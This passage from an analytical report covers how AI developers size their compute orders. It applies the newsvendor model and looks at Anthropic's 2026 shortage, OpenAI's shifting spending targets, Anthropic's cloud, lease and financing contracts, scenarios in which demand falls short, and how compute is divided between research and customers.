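All these answers, like Amodei's, are in the hundreds of billions, but the highest is more than three times the lowest. To narrow that range much, a planner would need fairly accurate estimates of Cu and Co, and both are hard to measure.

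### Bankruptcy, lost customers and research

The newsvendor rule maximizes average profit, so it gives a $200 billion loss ten times the weight of a $20 billion loss. That is wrong if the company could survive the smaller loss but not the larger one.

Suppose an order has a 90% chance of earning $100 billion and a 10% chance of losing $200 billion. Its average gain is $70 billion, but if the company can't raise $200 billion to cover the loss, it has a 10% chance of going bankrupt and losing all its future profits. Developers place a new order every year, and a company that made this same bet five years running would have a 41% chance of going bankrupt at some point. A developer with limited savings should therefore order less than the simple formula suggests.

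Developers also have reason to order more capacity, because running short can lose them sales. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said that a developer short of compute has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer capacity that may cost more. A customer who hits a usage limit may move to a competitor and stay there, and the developer would then lose years of sales.

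A shortage can also slow research, if the developer takes chips from its researchers to keep customers happy. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt to estimate how much compute matters to progress in AI software:

Progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

With the same researchers, halving R&D compute would slow progress by about 27%. A 40% cut would slow it by about 20%, while a 40% increase would speed it up by only 16%. If the formula is roughly right, losing research compute slows progress more than gaining the same amount speeds it up. However, the exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli uses them to study past progress, not to advise on compute orders.

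A developer that orders too much serving capacity can use the excess for research, which reduces the loss. But Amodei argued that returns to research compute diminish quickly. In his example, a developer that already spends $50 billion a year on research compute gets much less from each dollar of the next $20 billion, and might do better to hire stronger engineers.

A company that owns its chips can also rent out those it doesn't need, as SpaceX does to Anthropic. But the rent would probably fall just when the company most needed it, because if demand for AI were weak across the industry, several developers would have idle chips at the same time.

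### Why the average ratio misleads

The ratio of $2.08 is an average across all of Anthropic's compute in one quarter. A planner deciding how much to order needs to know what the last dollar spent would earn, which can be much more or much less.

During a shortage, revenue per dollar spent on compute can be much higher. Tunguz (2026), in *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*, quotes an estimate that a megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million and has earned Anthropic as much as $50 million. At a cost of $10 million, that is $5 of revenue per dollar. The estimate covers only compute that serves customers, and it describes a peak. Research compute brings in no revenue while the developer is using it, so the company-wide ratio is lower.

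After a shortage, an extra dollar of compute can bring in much less revenue than the average dollar. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, so average revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to about $1.70. Anthropic spent more than $4 billion more on compute than in the previous quarter and took in $5.2 billion more from customers, so each additional dollar of compute came with only about $1.20 of additional revenue. If that were the true return, Anthropic should, under the newsvendor rule, aim for only about a 17% chance of meeting all demand.

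It probably understates the true return, because some of the extra compute went into models that hadn't yet earned anything, and new customers may take months to use capacity that the developer is already paying for. But the $2.08 return was unusually high. It came from a quarter in which customers wanted more than Anthropic could easily supply, so its chips were busier than usual. A planner who used that figure to set the next order would be treating the effects of a shortage as permanent.

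Prices affect the ratio too. If a developer orders enough capacity to serve everyone, some of it may go to customers who will buy only at a discount. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to cut its prices, as Kahn noted. A cut would lower the return on all of its serving capacity, including what it already had.

### The case for ordering early and large

OpenAI has made the opposite case. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years, when its annualized revenue was about $20 billion. Altman considered too little computing power a "more significant and more likely" risk than too much. He argued that OpenAI had to start at once because large projects take a long time to build, and that it was already limiting how much customers could use its products. He also wrote that if OpenAI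 got this wrong and couldn't fix it, the company should fail, and others would serve its customers.

In terms of the newsvendor model, Altman is saying that Cu is large, because a developer without enough compute loses both customers and progress, while Amodei is saying that Co is large, because one bad order can destroy the company. Altman also thinks a shortage is more likely, which is a separate claim about demand. In the cycle Friar describes, compute helps create its own demand. If so, a developer that plans for low demand and orders little compute may help cause that low demand.

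Patel made a similar argument to Amodei. He said that if customers were slow to adopt a "country of geniuses", the developer could use the geniuses itself to start companies or improve AI. Amodei asked whether spending $1 trillion a year on compute would bring much more than spending $300 billion would. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that it would bring some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

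Amodei also argued that the industry was already building roughly what Patel wanted. He estimated that it would add 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this amount would roughly triple each year, reaching perhaps 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. No developer could buy $10 trillion of compute for 2027, because nobody could produce that much.

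Patel's strongest point was that Amodei's caution seemed to suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei rejected that timeline and said he would be surprised if the industry didn't earn trillions before 2030. His caution is consistent with that forecast, because being off by a single year is enough to cause the bankruptcy he fears. Outsiders therefore can't infer much about a developer's AI forecasts from the size of its orders, since a company that expects very rapid progress may still order cautiously if it can't survive a delay.

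### OpenAI's changing targets

OpenAI has changed its planned spending on compute several times since Altman's post. In February 2026 it told investors that it was aiming for about $600 billion by 2030. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reported an increase to $750 billion in July, which OpenAI hoped would give its models an edge. In a presentation prepared for a computing deal that same month, OpenAI gave a figure of $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The Financial Times reported the presentation's contents in September.

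| Date | Amount | Period | What the figure covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | about eight years | Infrastructure commitments | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | to 2030 | Compute | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | to 2030 | Compute | $150 billion |
| July 2026 (presentation) | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure | $171 billion |

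The last column assumes that every plan ending in 2030 covers five years. The changes look much smaller per year than they did in the headlines. The total in OpenAI's plan fell by more than half in February, with much of the drop due to counting fewer years. The yearly figure fell by about 30%, and by July it was almost back to its original level. Stan cautions that part of the July increase may also come from a change in definition, because the presentation added infrastructure to compute.

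Some of these figures are also targets rather than orders. The word "commitments" suggests signed contracts, but a company can easily revise a target. OpenAI's orders may therefore have changed much less than its announcements.

The July presentation also forecast revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from roughly $36 billion in 2026. That requires growth of about 77% a year, much slower than OpenAI's recent pace. If revenue grew steadily at that rate, it would total about $760 billion from 2026 through 2030, less than the planned spending on compute and infrastructure.

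Amodei's test of a one-year delay also applies to this plan. If revenue stayed at $36 billion in 2027 and then grew at the planned rate, OpenAI would take in about $446 billion by the end of 2030, $314 billion less than planned. Unless OpenAI cut its spending, this shortfall would more than double the $278 billion of cash burn in its forecast. OpenAI is therefore taking a smaller risk than the $1 trillion order Amodei warned about, but it is still counting on investors and partners to pay for any delay.

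### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

Anthropic ordered too little. Its capacity for 2026 came mostly from orders it had placed in earlier years, when it was much smaller. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres, a large commitment for a company whose annualized revenue was still under $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). But the new sites couldn't add much capacity in early 2026.

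Demand then grew faster than in Amodei's most optimistic case. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025. At tenfold annual growth, it would have reached about $35 billion by the end of July. It reached $65 billion instead, after more than tripling in the first quarter, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

There is less evidence on the shortage itself. UncoverAlpha, an investor's newsletter, reported in *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over* that Anthropic couldn't meet demand for Opus, one of its most capable models, without limiting use. It added that Anthropic didn't want to take compute from training because it could then fall behind on the next model. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* also linked the company's 2026 purchases to strained supply. Neither source shows how many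 sales Anthropic lost.

Anthropic's purchases are consistent with a company catching up. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes two large deals from April 2026. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Its deal with Google and Broadcom covers about 3.5 gigawatts, with deliveries starting in 2027. In May, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would rent time on its Colossus computing clusters for $1.25 billion a month, and that either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Forlini reported that by October the two companies had signed further deals, bringing the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029.

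The original SpaceX contract alone costs $3.75 billion a quarter, so it could account for most of the rise in Anthropic's compute spending between the second and third quarters. It also shows that a developer can sometimes make up for an order that was too small, if another company has working chips to spare. That makes it less risky to order cautiously. Because the notice period is short, Anthropic could also stop paying within three months if demand fell.

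Developers may not be able to rely on late purchases for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* found that others still hold a lot of the world's AI compute, but Epoch expects the top developers to take a much larger share within a few years. Once they do, a developer that has ordered too little will have fewer places to get the rest.

The shortage doesn't seem to have done Anthropic lasting harm. Its revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, and it reported its first operating profit in the second, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The profit fits Amodei's remark that developers make a profit when they underestimate demand. By April, Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI, with run-rate revenue of $30 billion to OpenAI's $24 billion, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic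 Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*. OpenAI had started the year with more compute than Anthropic, but that wasn't enough to keep it ahead.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown mainly on the quality of Anthropic's models compared with those of OpenAI and others, along with customers' worries about data retention and perhaps a seasonal dip. A lack of chips probably wasn't the main reason, because compute spending rose by more than 70% in the same quarter. The earlier shortage may still have contributed by delaying research, but nobody outside the company can tell.

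On the evidence so far, Amodei's caution cost Anthropic some sales but didn't stop it from becoming the larger business. It is much less clear whether a bigger order would have been reckless. Anthropic would have used all the extra capacity in the first half of 2026, and an investor who judged only by those months would conclude that Altman was right. But Amodei's argument is about what happens in a bad year, which neither company has had yet.

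Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion by November, which shows how quickly a cautious buyer's orders can grow once its revenue grows. The contracts run until 2045, so the total isn't comparable with OpenAI's plan for 2030.

### How accurate are revenue forecasts?

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

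This seems to support larger orders, but Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about progress. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. A planner who trusted their dates could have been a year early, which is the mistake Amodei warns about. Todd's finding about the leaders concerns AI progress in general, so it doesn't show that their revenue forecasts were too high.

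The companies seem to have underestimated their revenue growth. Early in 2026, Epoch AI called it aggressive to assume that recent growth would continue, and cited reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic expected slower growth that year. But the two companies' combined revenue run-rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye. That was a 3.5-fold increase in eight months, after slightly more than fourfold growth in all of 2025.

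Forecasts over a few months are much more accurate. After the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic reportedly told investors to expect $10.9 billion in the second, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The actual figure was about 6% higher. But a developer ordering compute needs a forecast one or two years ahead, and small differences in the growth rate have large effects over that time.

Anthropic's revenue grew about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters and about 1.45-fold between the second and third. Over a year, revenue would grow 37-fold at the faster pace and 4.4-fold at the slower one. A planner extending the latest trend in July would therefore have forecast a growth multiple more than eight times as high as in October.

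Williams thinks the slowdown could mean that demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, is nearing saturation. In that case the company could struggle to pay for the compute it has ordered. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Even if growth only matches the third quarter's 45%, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $24 billion, an annual rate of $97 billion. Anthropic would then have grown almost tenfold in 2026, close to the pace Amodei had thought too dangerous to plan for. It would still need another tenfold year to reach the $1 trillion in his example.

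## Contracts, finance and construction

When a developer orders compute, the chips often don't exist yet and construction of the building may not have started. Somebody has to pay for both and connect them to enough electricity. Anthropic is the best independent developer to follow through these steps, because its S-1 of October 2026 and the amendments it filed in November describe its contracts supplier by supplier.

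### Renting, leasing and owning

In a cloud rental, a cloud company owns the chips and the building, keeps the machines running and charges for their use. A developer that wants hundreds of thousands of chips usually has to reserve them for years under a take-or-pay contract. In an equipment lease, the developer rents only the chips for a fixed term and arranges the building and power separately. A developer can also buy chips and put them in a partner's building. This option costs the most up front, because chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

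Oracle has $638 billion of future revenue under contract, including $75 billion from deals in which customers pay in advance or supply their own chips, according to *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, an article by 鲍 and 张 on a Chinese financial news site.

Developers pay more for compute on short contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed $2.0 billion of non-cash charges from a donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" on long ones. Short-term compute made up about half of that quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill. If long contracts were a third cheaper,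 a discount assumed here for illustration, Anthropic would have saved $1.7 billion and made a profit. Some of the fall in its revenue-to-compute ratio that quarter was therefore due to higher compute prices rather than unused chips.

### Anthropic's contracts

The table shows Anthropic's four largest cloud contracts, using the amended filing for Google.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
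|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it hasn't delivered |
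| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage" (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). If Anthropic had spent only $100 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it would still owe the remaining $10 billion of the minimum, subject to some exceptions. Spread evenly, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

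SpaceXAI's terms are looser, though tighter than in the original agreement of May 2026. With the later deals, Anthropic's monthly bill will rise from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Zinner notes that the agreements now have initial periods, ending in January and March 2027, during which neither side can cancel. After that, SpaceX can cancel on the same terms as Anthropic, so a competitor could take back a large amount of capacity while Anthropic still needs it.

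Anthropic also leases equipment from Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips (TPUs). Those leases total $161.2 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

### Anthropic Direct

The equipment leases are part of a newer buying arrangement that the company calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power, and build and run the data centre, while Anthropic leases the chips inside. The first such site opened in 2026, and Anthropic names Fluidstack as a partner that develops and operates such sites, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

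Tully describes Anthropic as buying some of the chips, but so far the company has mostly leased them. Its capital expenditure was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, though it expects that to grow.

Anthropic's stated strategy is to secure data-centre space early and put off "larger accelerator investments", meaning the chips. This order makes sense because, by a rough calculation, leaving a finished building empty wastes far less money than leaving chips unused. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt site, the chips and other equipment cost about $30 billion and everything else about $8 billion. The equipment costs about $500 million a month when spread over five years, the length of the Broadcom leases. The rest costs about $30 million a month over 20 years. Waiting also lets Anthropic choose among newer chips from the four families it can use, which come from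 Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD.

Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud company would otherwise carry. Some of its power and data-centre agreements have initial terms of 20 years and prices that rise annually. Several planned sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic has to pay for the fuel with no limit on the price. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's power contract. Each site will need several generations of chips before its power agreement ends.

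Anthropic hopes Direct will make it less dependent on cloud companies that compete with it. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" or learn about its plans from its orders.

### Why the published totals differ

Articles about Anthropic's commitments have given totals from $269 billion to more than $900 billion. The totals differ mostly because the articles count different contracts, as of different dates.

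| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $269 billion | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft in the original filing |
| $475 billion | Cloud purchases, including the SpaceXAI capacity that Anthropic can cancel |
| $517 billion | A press tally of compute deals signed over 11 months |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for future Google chips |
| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and leased equipment |
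| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases signed up to the amendment of November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | The same measure in the amendment of November 10 |

Of Kahn's $475 billion, $389.9 billion is for the four large cloud contracts and the remaining $85 billion is for smaller suppliers, including Nscale and Lambda. Adding the Broadcom leases gives $636 billion, close to Tully's $630 billion for seven contracts. The $517 billion figure comes from The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

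Forlini writes that Anthropic signed a $417 billion deal with several providers on December 31, 2025. That date can't be right, because on that day Anthropic had only $54.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchases and about $50.2 billion of leases that hadn't started, according to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the filing. Anthropic probably signed the $417 billion of contracts after December 31, since companies often list major deals signed after the end of the financial year in a note to that year's accounts.

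By June 30, 2026, the purchases had grown to about $265.6 billion and the leases to about $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements then added about $245 billion. The three figures total $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the filing's categories overlap, so this total may count some contracts twice. The November totals are safer to use because Anthropic calculated them itself.

The November totals exclude payments Anthropic expects to make for more Google chips between 2028 and 2031. The amount depends on how many chips arrive and at what price. Anthropic originally estimated $125 billion to $150 billion. After the first amendment, Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) put the estimate at $150 billion to $175 billion.

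The $895.4 billion total also includes $213.8 billion in contracts that may never go ahead, because they depend on unmet conditions or include a right to terminate. Some suppliers still have to borrow the money, find a site or get permits. The remaining $682 billion or so, 76% of the total, is on firmer terms. Tully had counted 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, as non-cancellable.

EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contracted payments falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. After the first year, the payments average about $117 billion a year through 2030, three times Anthropic's rate of compute spending in the third quarter. The contracts already signed for 2031 to 2045 average only $30 billion a year, though Anthropic will surely sign more by then.

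### Where the money comes from

An independent developer can sell shares to pay bills that its revenue doesn't yet cover. Anthropic raised $65 billion from investors in May 2026, according to Tully, and its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Shares suit a risky business because the company doesn't have to repay shareholders if demand falls short.

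Some of Anthropic's shareholders are also its suppliers. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and may provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares in April and may provide up to $15 billion more. The shares are non-voting, and the agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, although each can waive its own cap.

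Google and Amazon attach conditions to the extra money. Zinner explains that Google's money depends on certain compute agreements and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, and that Google can defer some of it if revenue misses its targets. Amazon provides its money in $5 billion installments as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Anthropic also owes Amazon $6.2 billion on older, interest-free loans. When these fall due, Amazon may deduct the amount owed from its payments to Anthropic.

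Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of rent on the equipment it leases to the company. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the interest rate is normally 9% a year and rises to 13% for notes issued during a breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9%, $1 billion of rent paid this way would become a debt of $1.56 billion after five years. In the meantime, Anthropic would report stronger cash flow than if it had paid the rent in cash.

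Suppliers also borrow to build capacity for developers. OpenAI has signed contracts with Oracle for 6 gigawatts, most of it still in development, according to 鲍 and 张. At $38 billion a gigawatt, building 6 gigawatts would cost about $228 billion. Oracle reported free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion and capital expenditure of $55.7 billion with its fourth-quarter results. It expects to spend about $70 billion net in its 2027 financial year and plans to raise about $40 billion by borrowing and selling shares.

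CoreWeave, a much smaller cloud company that specialises in AI, had about $104 billion of orders at the end of June 2026 and free cash flow of minus $5.7 billion for the quarter. It relies on loans, customers' advance payments and share sales.

OpenAI spreads its orders across several suppliers. It has an eight-year, $138 billion agreement with Amazon that includes 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips. It has also promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, on a schedule that neither company has published.

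Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs can draw on their parent companies' cash. Alphabet's upper limit for capital expenditure in 2026 is $185 billion, and Meta's is $135 billion. At $38 billion a gigawatt, Alphabet's limit would pay for nearly 5 gigawatts of AI data centres and Meta's for about 3.6. But Alphabet also has to supply cloud customers, including Anthropic.

Parent companies can run short of cash too. In October, Radar Digital reported that Meta was seeking to raise up to $95 billion for AI by selling shares. The full amount would equal 70% of the maximum Meta had planned to spend on capital projects in 2026.

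### How OpenAI's spending rose while its cash burn fell

OpenAI's planned compute spending to 2030 rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July. Yet its projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Stan says this is because partners finance much of the construction.

Suppose a developer wants $10 billion of chips at the start of 2029. If it buys them, all $10 billion counts as cash burn before the end of 2030. If a partner buys them and rents them to the developer for $2.5 billion a year over five years, the developer pays only $5 billion by then. Renting costs more in total, at $12.5 billion, but halves the developer's cash burn through 2030.

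Partners' financing is one possible explanation, but a higher revenue forecast or lower spending on anything except compute would also reduce cash burn. The figures also aren't fully comparable, because the $856 billion includes infrastructure, and the $600 billion target is from February while the $305 billion forecast is from May. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI's compute plans changed between May and July.

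The July figures can be consistent even if partners pay for little. If revenue grows steadily, OpenAI's forecast implies a total of about $760 billion from 2026 to 2030. With another $278 billion of cash burn, the company can spend about $1,038 billion. After $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, $182 billion remains for staff and everything else, or about $36 billion a year. That seems possible for a company of OpenAI's size. The forecast depends much more on revenue growing almost tenfold than on who pays for the buildings.

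Stan points out that a company's free cash flow doesn't include debt its partners take on. If Oracle borrows to build a data centre for OpenAI, the debt appears in Oracle's accounts. If OpenAI's cash burn then falls, some of the risk may have moved to Oracle, but an investor might think the whole project has become safer.

### Do suppliers pay for their own sales?

In April 2026, Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Critics of such deals argue that suppliers are lending customers the money to buy their products, which makes demand look stronger than it is. The orders then help suppliers raise money to build more. Sean calculates that Anthropic's order makes up about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog, the future revenue its cloud customers have promised.

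Suppliers also profit when their stakes in AI developers rise in value. Amazon recorded a $16.8 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. If demand for AI fell, Amazon could lose both a large customer and much of the value of that investment.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it took in $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, so it didn't need suppliers to fund those bills. Google, Amazon and Broadcom have together offered up to $77 billion in further financing, less than 9% of Anthropic's commitments. Anthropic also used the capacity, because it had more demand than it could serve.

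That is a good answer for 2026, although some of the revenue came from the suppliers, which also buy Claude. It is a weaker answer for later years. The $77 billion is more than all the payments due in the next 12 months, so it could help substantially in a crisis. But Google can hold back some of its money if revenue falls below target, and Amazon pays only as capacity grows, so Anthropic would find this financing easiest to get when business was good and it needed the money least.

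OpenAI has less of a defence, because it expects its spending to far exceed its revenue until 2030. It needs outside money even if its forecast is right.

### From a contract to a working data centre

Anthropic says it orders compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, but individual deals vary a lot.

| Capacity | Contract signed | Expected availability |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's existing data centres | May 2026 | Growing through May and June 2026 |
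| Microsoft's cloud | November 2025 | From November 2026 |
| Additional Google chips | By October 2026 | 2028 to 2031 |

SpaceX could deliver within weeks because its chips were already running. Google's chips will take one to five years, partly because Anthropic's order covers several years.

Chips are often the first bottleneck. 鲍 and 张 report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recently said supply could meet only about 70% of demand. Factories make processors on silicon wafers, then mount them next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a base called a substrate. A shortage of any of these parts holds up the finished chip, so extra wafers don't help a chip company that can't get enough memory.

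A developer can reduce its dependence on Nvidia by using other chips. OpenAI has designed one, called Jalapeno, with Broadcom, which plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of the chips in its 2027 financial year. Jalapeno may still need some of the same scarce parts as Nvidia's chips, especially memory. Broadcom has warned that the supply of land, power and data-centre buildings will determine when the capacity goes into service.

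Getting power to a site is hard to speed up because the site needs either its own generators or a grid connection, which may require the local utility to build new lines and substations first. Anthropic's planned gas plants avoid some of that wait, but somebody has to finance and build them. Lenders want a customer who will pay for decades, and Anthropic's 20-year agreements provide one. Global Data Center Hub considers power the tightest constraint on Anthropic's plans.

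Land is useful only if it has power nearby and permission to build. The building's shell then has to accommodate the weight, cooling and electrical needs of chips that may not be on sale yet when construction starts. Anthropic's plan to choose the chips later helps only if the building can handle the ones it picks.

Financing can also cause delays. Anthropic warns that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips and build sites, and that if borrowing becomes too expensive, they may deliver late, deliver less or not deliver at all. Delays affect even large companies. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the capacity it rents was arriving later than planned, Sean reports.

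Who pays for a delay depends on the contract. If Microsoft is late delivering a block, Anthropic can cancel that block and owe nothing, but it still lacks the chips it was counting on. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic arranges chips and buildings separately, so if the chips arrive on time but the power doesn't, it may have to start paying rent on equipment it can't turn on. At $500 million a month for a one-gigawatt site, a six-month delay would cost $3 billion.

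### If demand falls short

According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a slow-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. The November filing makes it possible to test a worse scenario.

Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion, and its running costs other than compute stayed at about $5.7 billion a quarter. It would lose about $26 billion in the first year and $72 billion in each year after that, as payments on its contracts rose. With about $213 billion to draw on, including the money from the share sale, it would run out of money in the first half of 2030. If revenue instead halved immediately, it would run out in early 2029.

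This calculation assumes that Anthropic would pay every commitment on schedule and borrow nothing, and it spreads the payments evenly from late 2027 to 2030. In practice, the company would have several years to cut its bills, a much better position than the sudden bankruptcy in Amodei's trillion-dollar example. But it would probably have to start cutting long before the cash ran out, because investors and suppliers would expect the shortfall.

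Anthropic could first cancel the SpaceXAI agreements, which would save up to $3.1 billion a month after the notice period. It could then try to rent out spare capacity, if its contracts allowed that. If it didn't need 30% of the $70.7 billion of compute due in the first year, and could get only half price for it because other developers were selling too, it would lose about $10.6 billion.

Anthropic might also persuade its suppliers to accept less. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon averages $11 billion a year, less than 5% of the stake's value. If insisting on full payment would push Anthropic towards bankruptcy, Amazon might do better to protect its stake by delaying or reducing the bill. It could ask for something in return, such as more shares or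 a longer contract.

Suppliers without a large stake in Anthropic have less reason to be generous, and some couldn't afford to be. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of each supplier's Anthropic contract with the supplier's revenue. The contract was worth 1.5% of revenue for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Alphabet, 39% for Broadcom, 63% for SpaceX and about 23 times current revenue for Nscale. Alphabet could absorb the loss of Anthropic's business and use the chips itself, but Nscale would have to find new customers for capacity it had built, or was still building, for a much larger company.

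Anthropic's shareholders, including Google and Amazon, would lose money first. If Anthropic couldn't pay its debts, Broadcom could be left with notes worth much less than the rent they replaced. Losses would then spread to data-centre companies and to the banks and bondholders that had lent to them. At OpenAI, more of the early losses could fall on Oracle and its lenders, because Oracle is borrowing to build sites before OpenAI starts paying for them. Alphabet and Meta would bear most of the loss themselves, though they could use some of the idle chips for search and advertising.

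Some assets would be easier to reuse than others. Broadcom could rent its chips to another customer, probably at a lower price. The owner of a gas plant built for a single data centre might have no other buyer nearby, with most of a 20-year contract still to run.

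## Dividing compute between research, training and customers

Managers have to decide how to divide their chips between uses, because a chip running a model for customers can't be used at the same time to test ideas for next year's model.

### Four uses for the same chips

Experiments take up more compute than anything else at the few developers for which estimates exist. Researchers use this compute to compare training recipes, generate artificial training text, study basic questions (including safety), and sometimes train large models that the company never releases. Developers divide the rest between final training runs, serving customers and using the models themselves, for example to write code or grade other models' answers.

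This internal use is hard to measure. The chips do the same work as when they serve a customer, but the cost counts as R&D if the work goes into the next model. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to separate because, as Denain and Wu note, it requires a lot of inference. The model has to attempt each problem before training can reward the attempt. None of the breakdowns below shows internal use separately.

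The amount of research Anthropic gives up when it uses chips for customers may be growing quickly, since the same chips can do more research as its models get better at it. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. According to Rijo, the company warned in November that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its safety framework.

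Some compute is hard to move between uses. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). Epoch AI warns that a developer may not control the chips behind products sold this way, in which case it can't switch them to research when sales are slow. Anthropic uses its own software to assign jobs to the different kinds of chip it rents. It told investors the software took "years of significant investment to build", Forlini reports.

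### How much of R&D goes into final runs

Denain and Wu compared what three developers spent on all R&D compute with the cost of training the models they released.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
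| Implied cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

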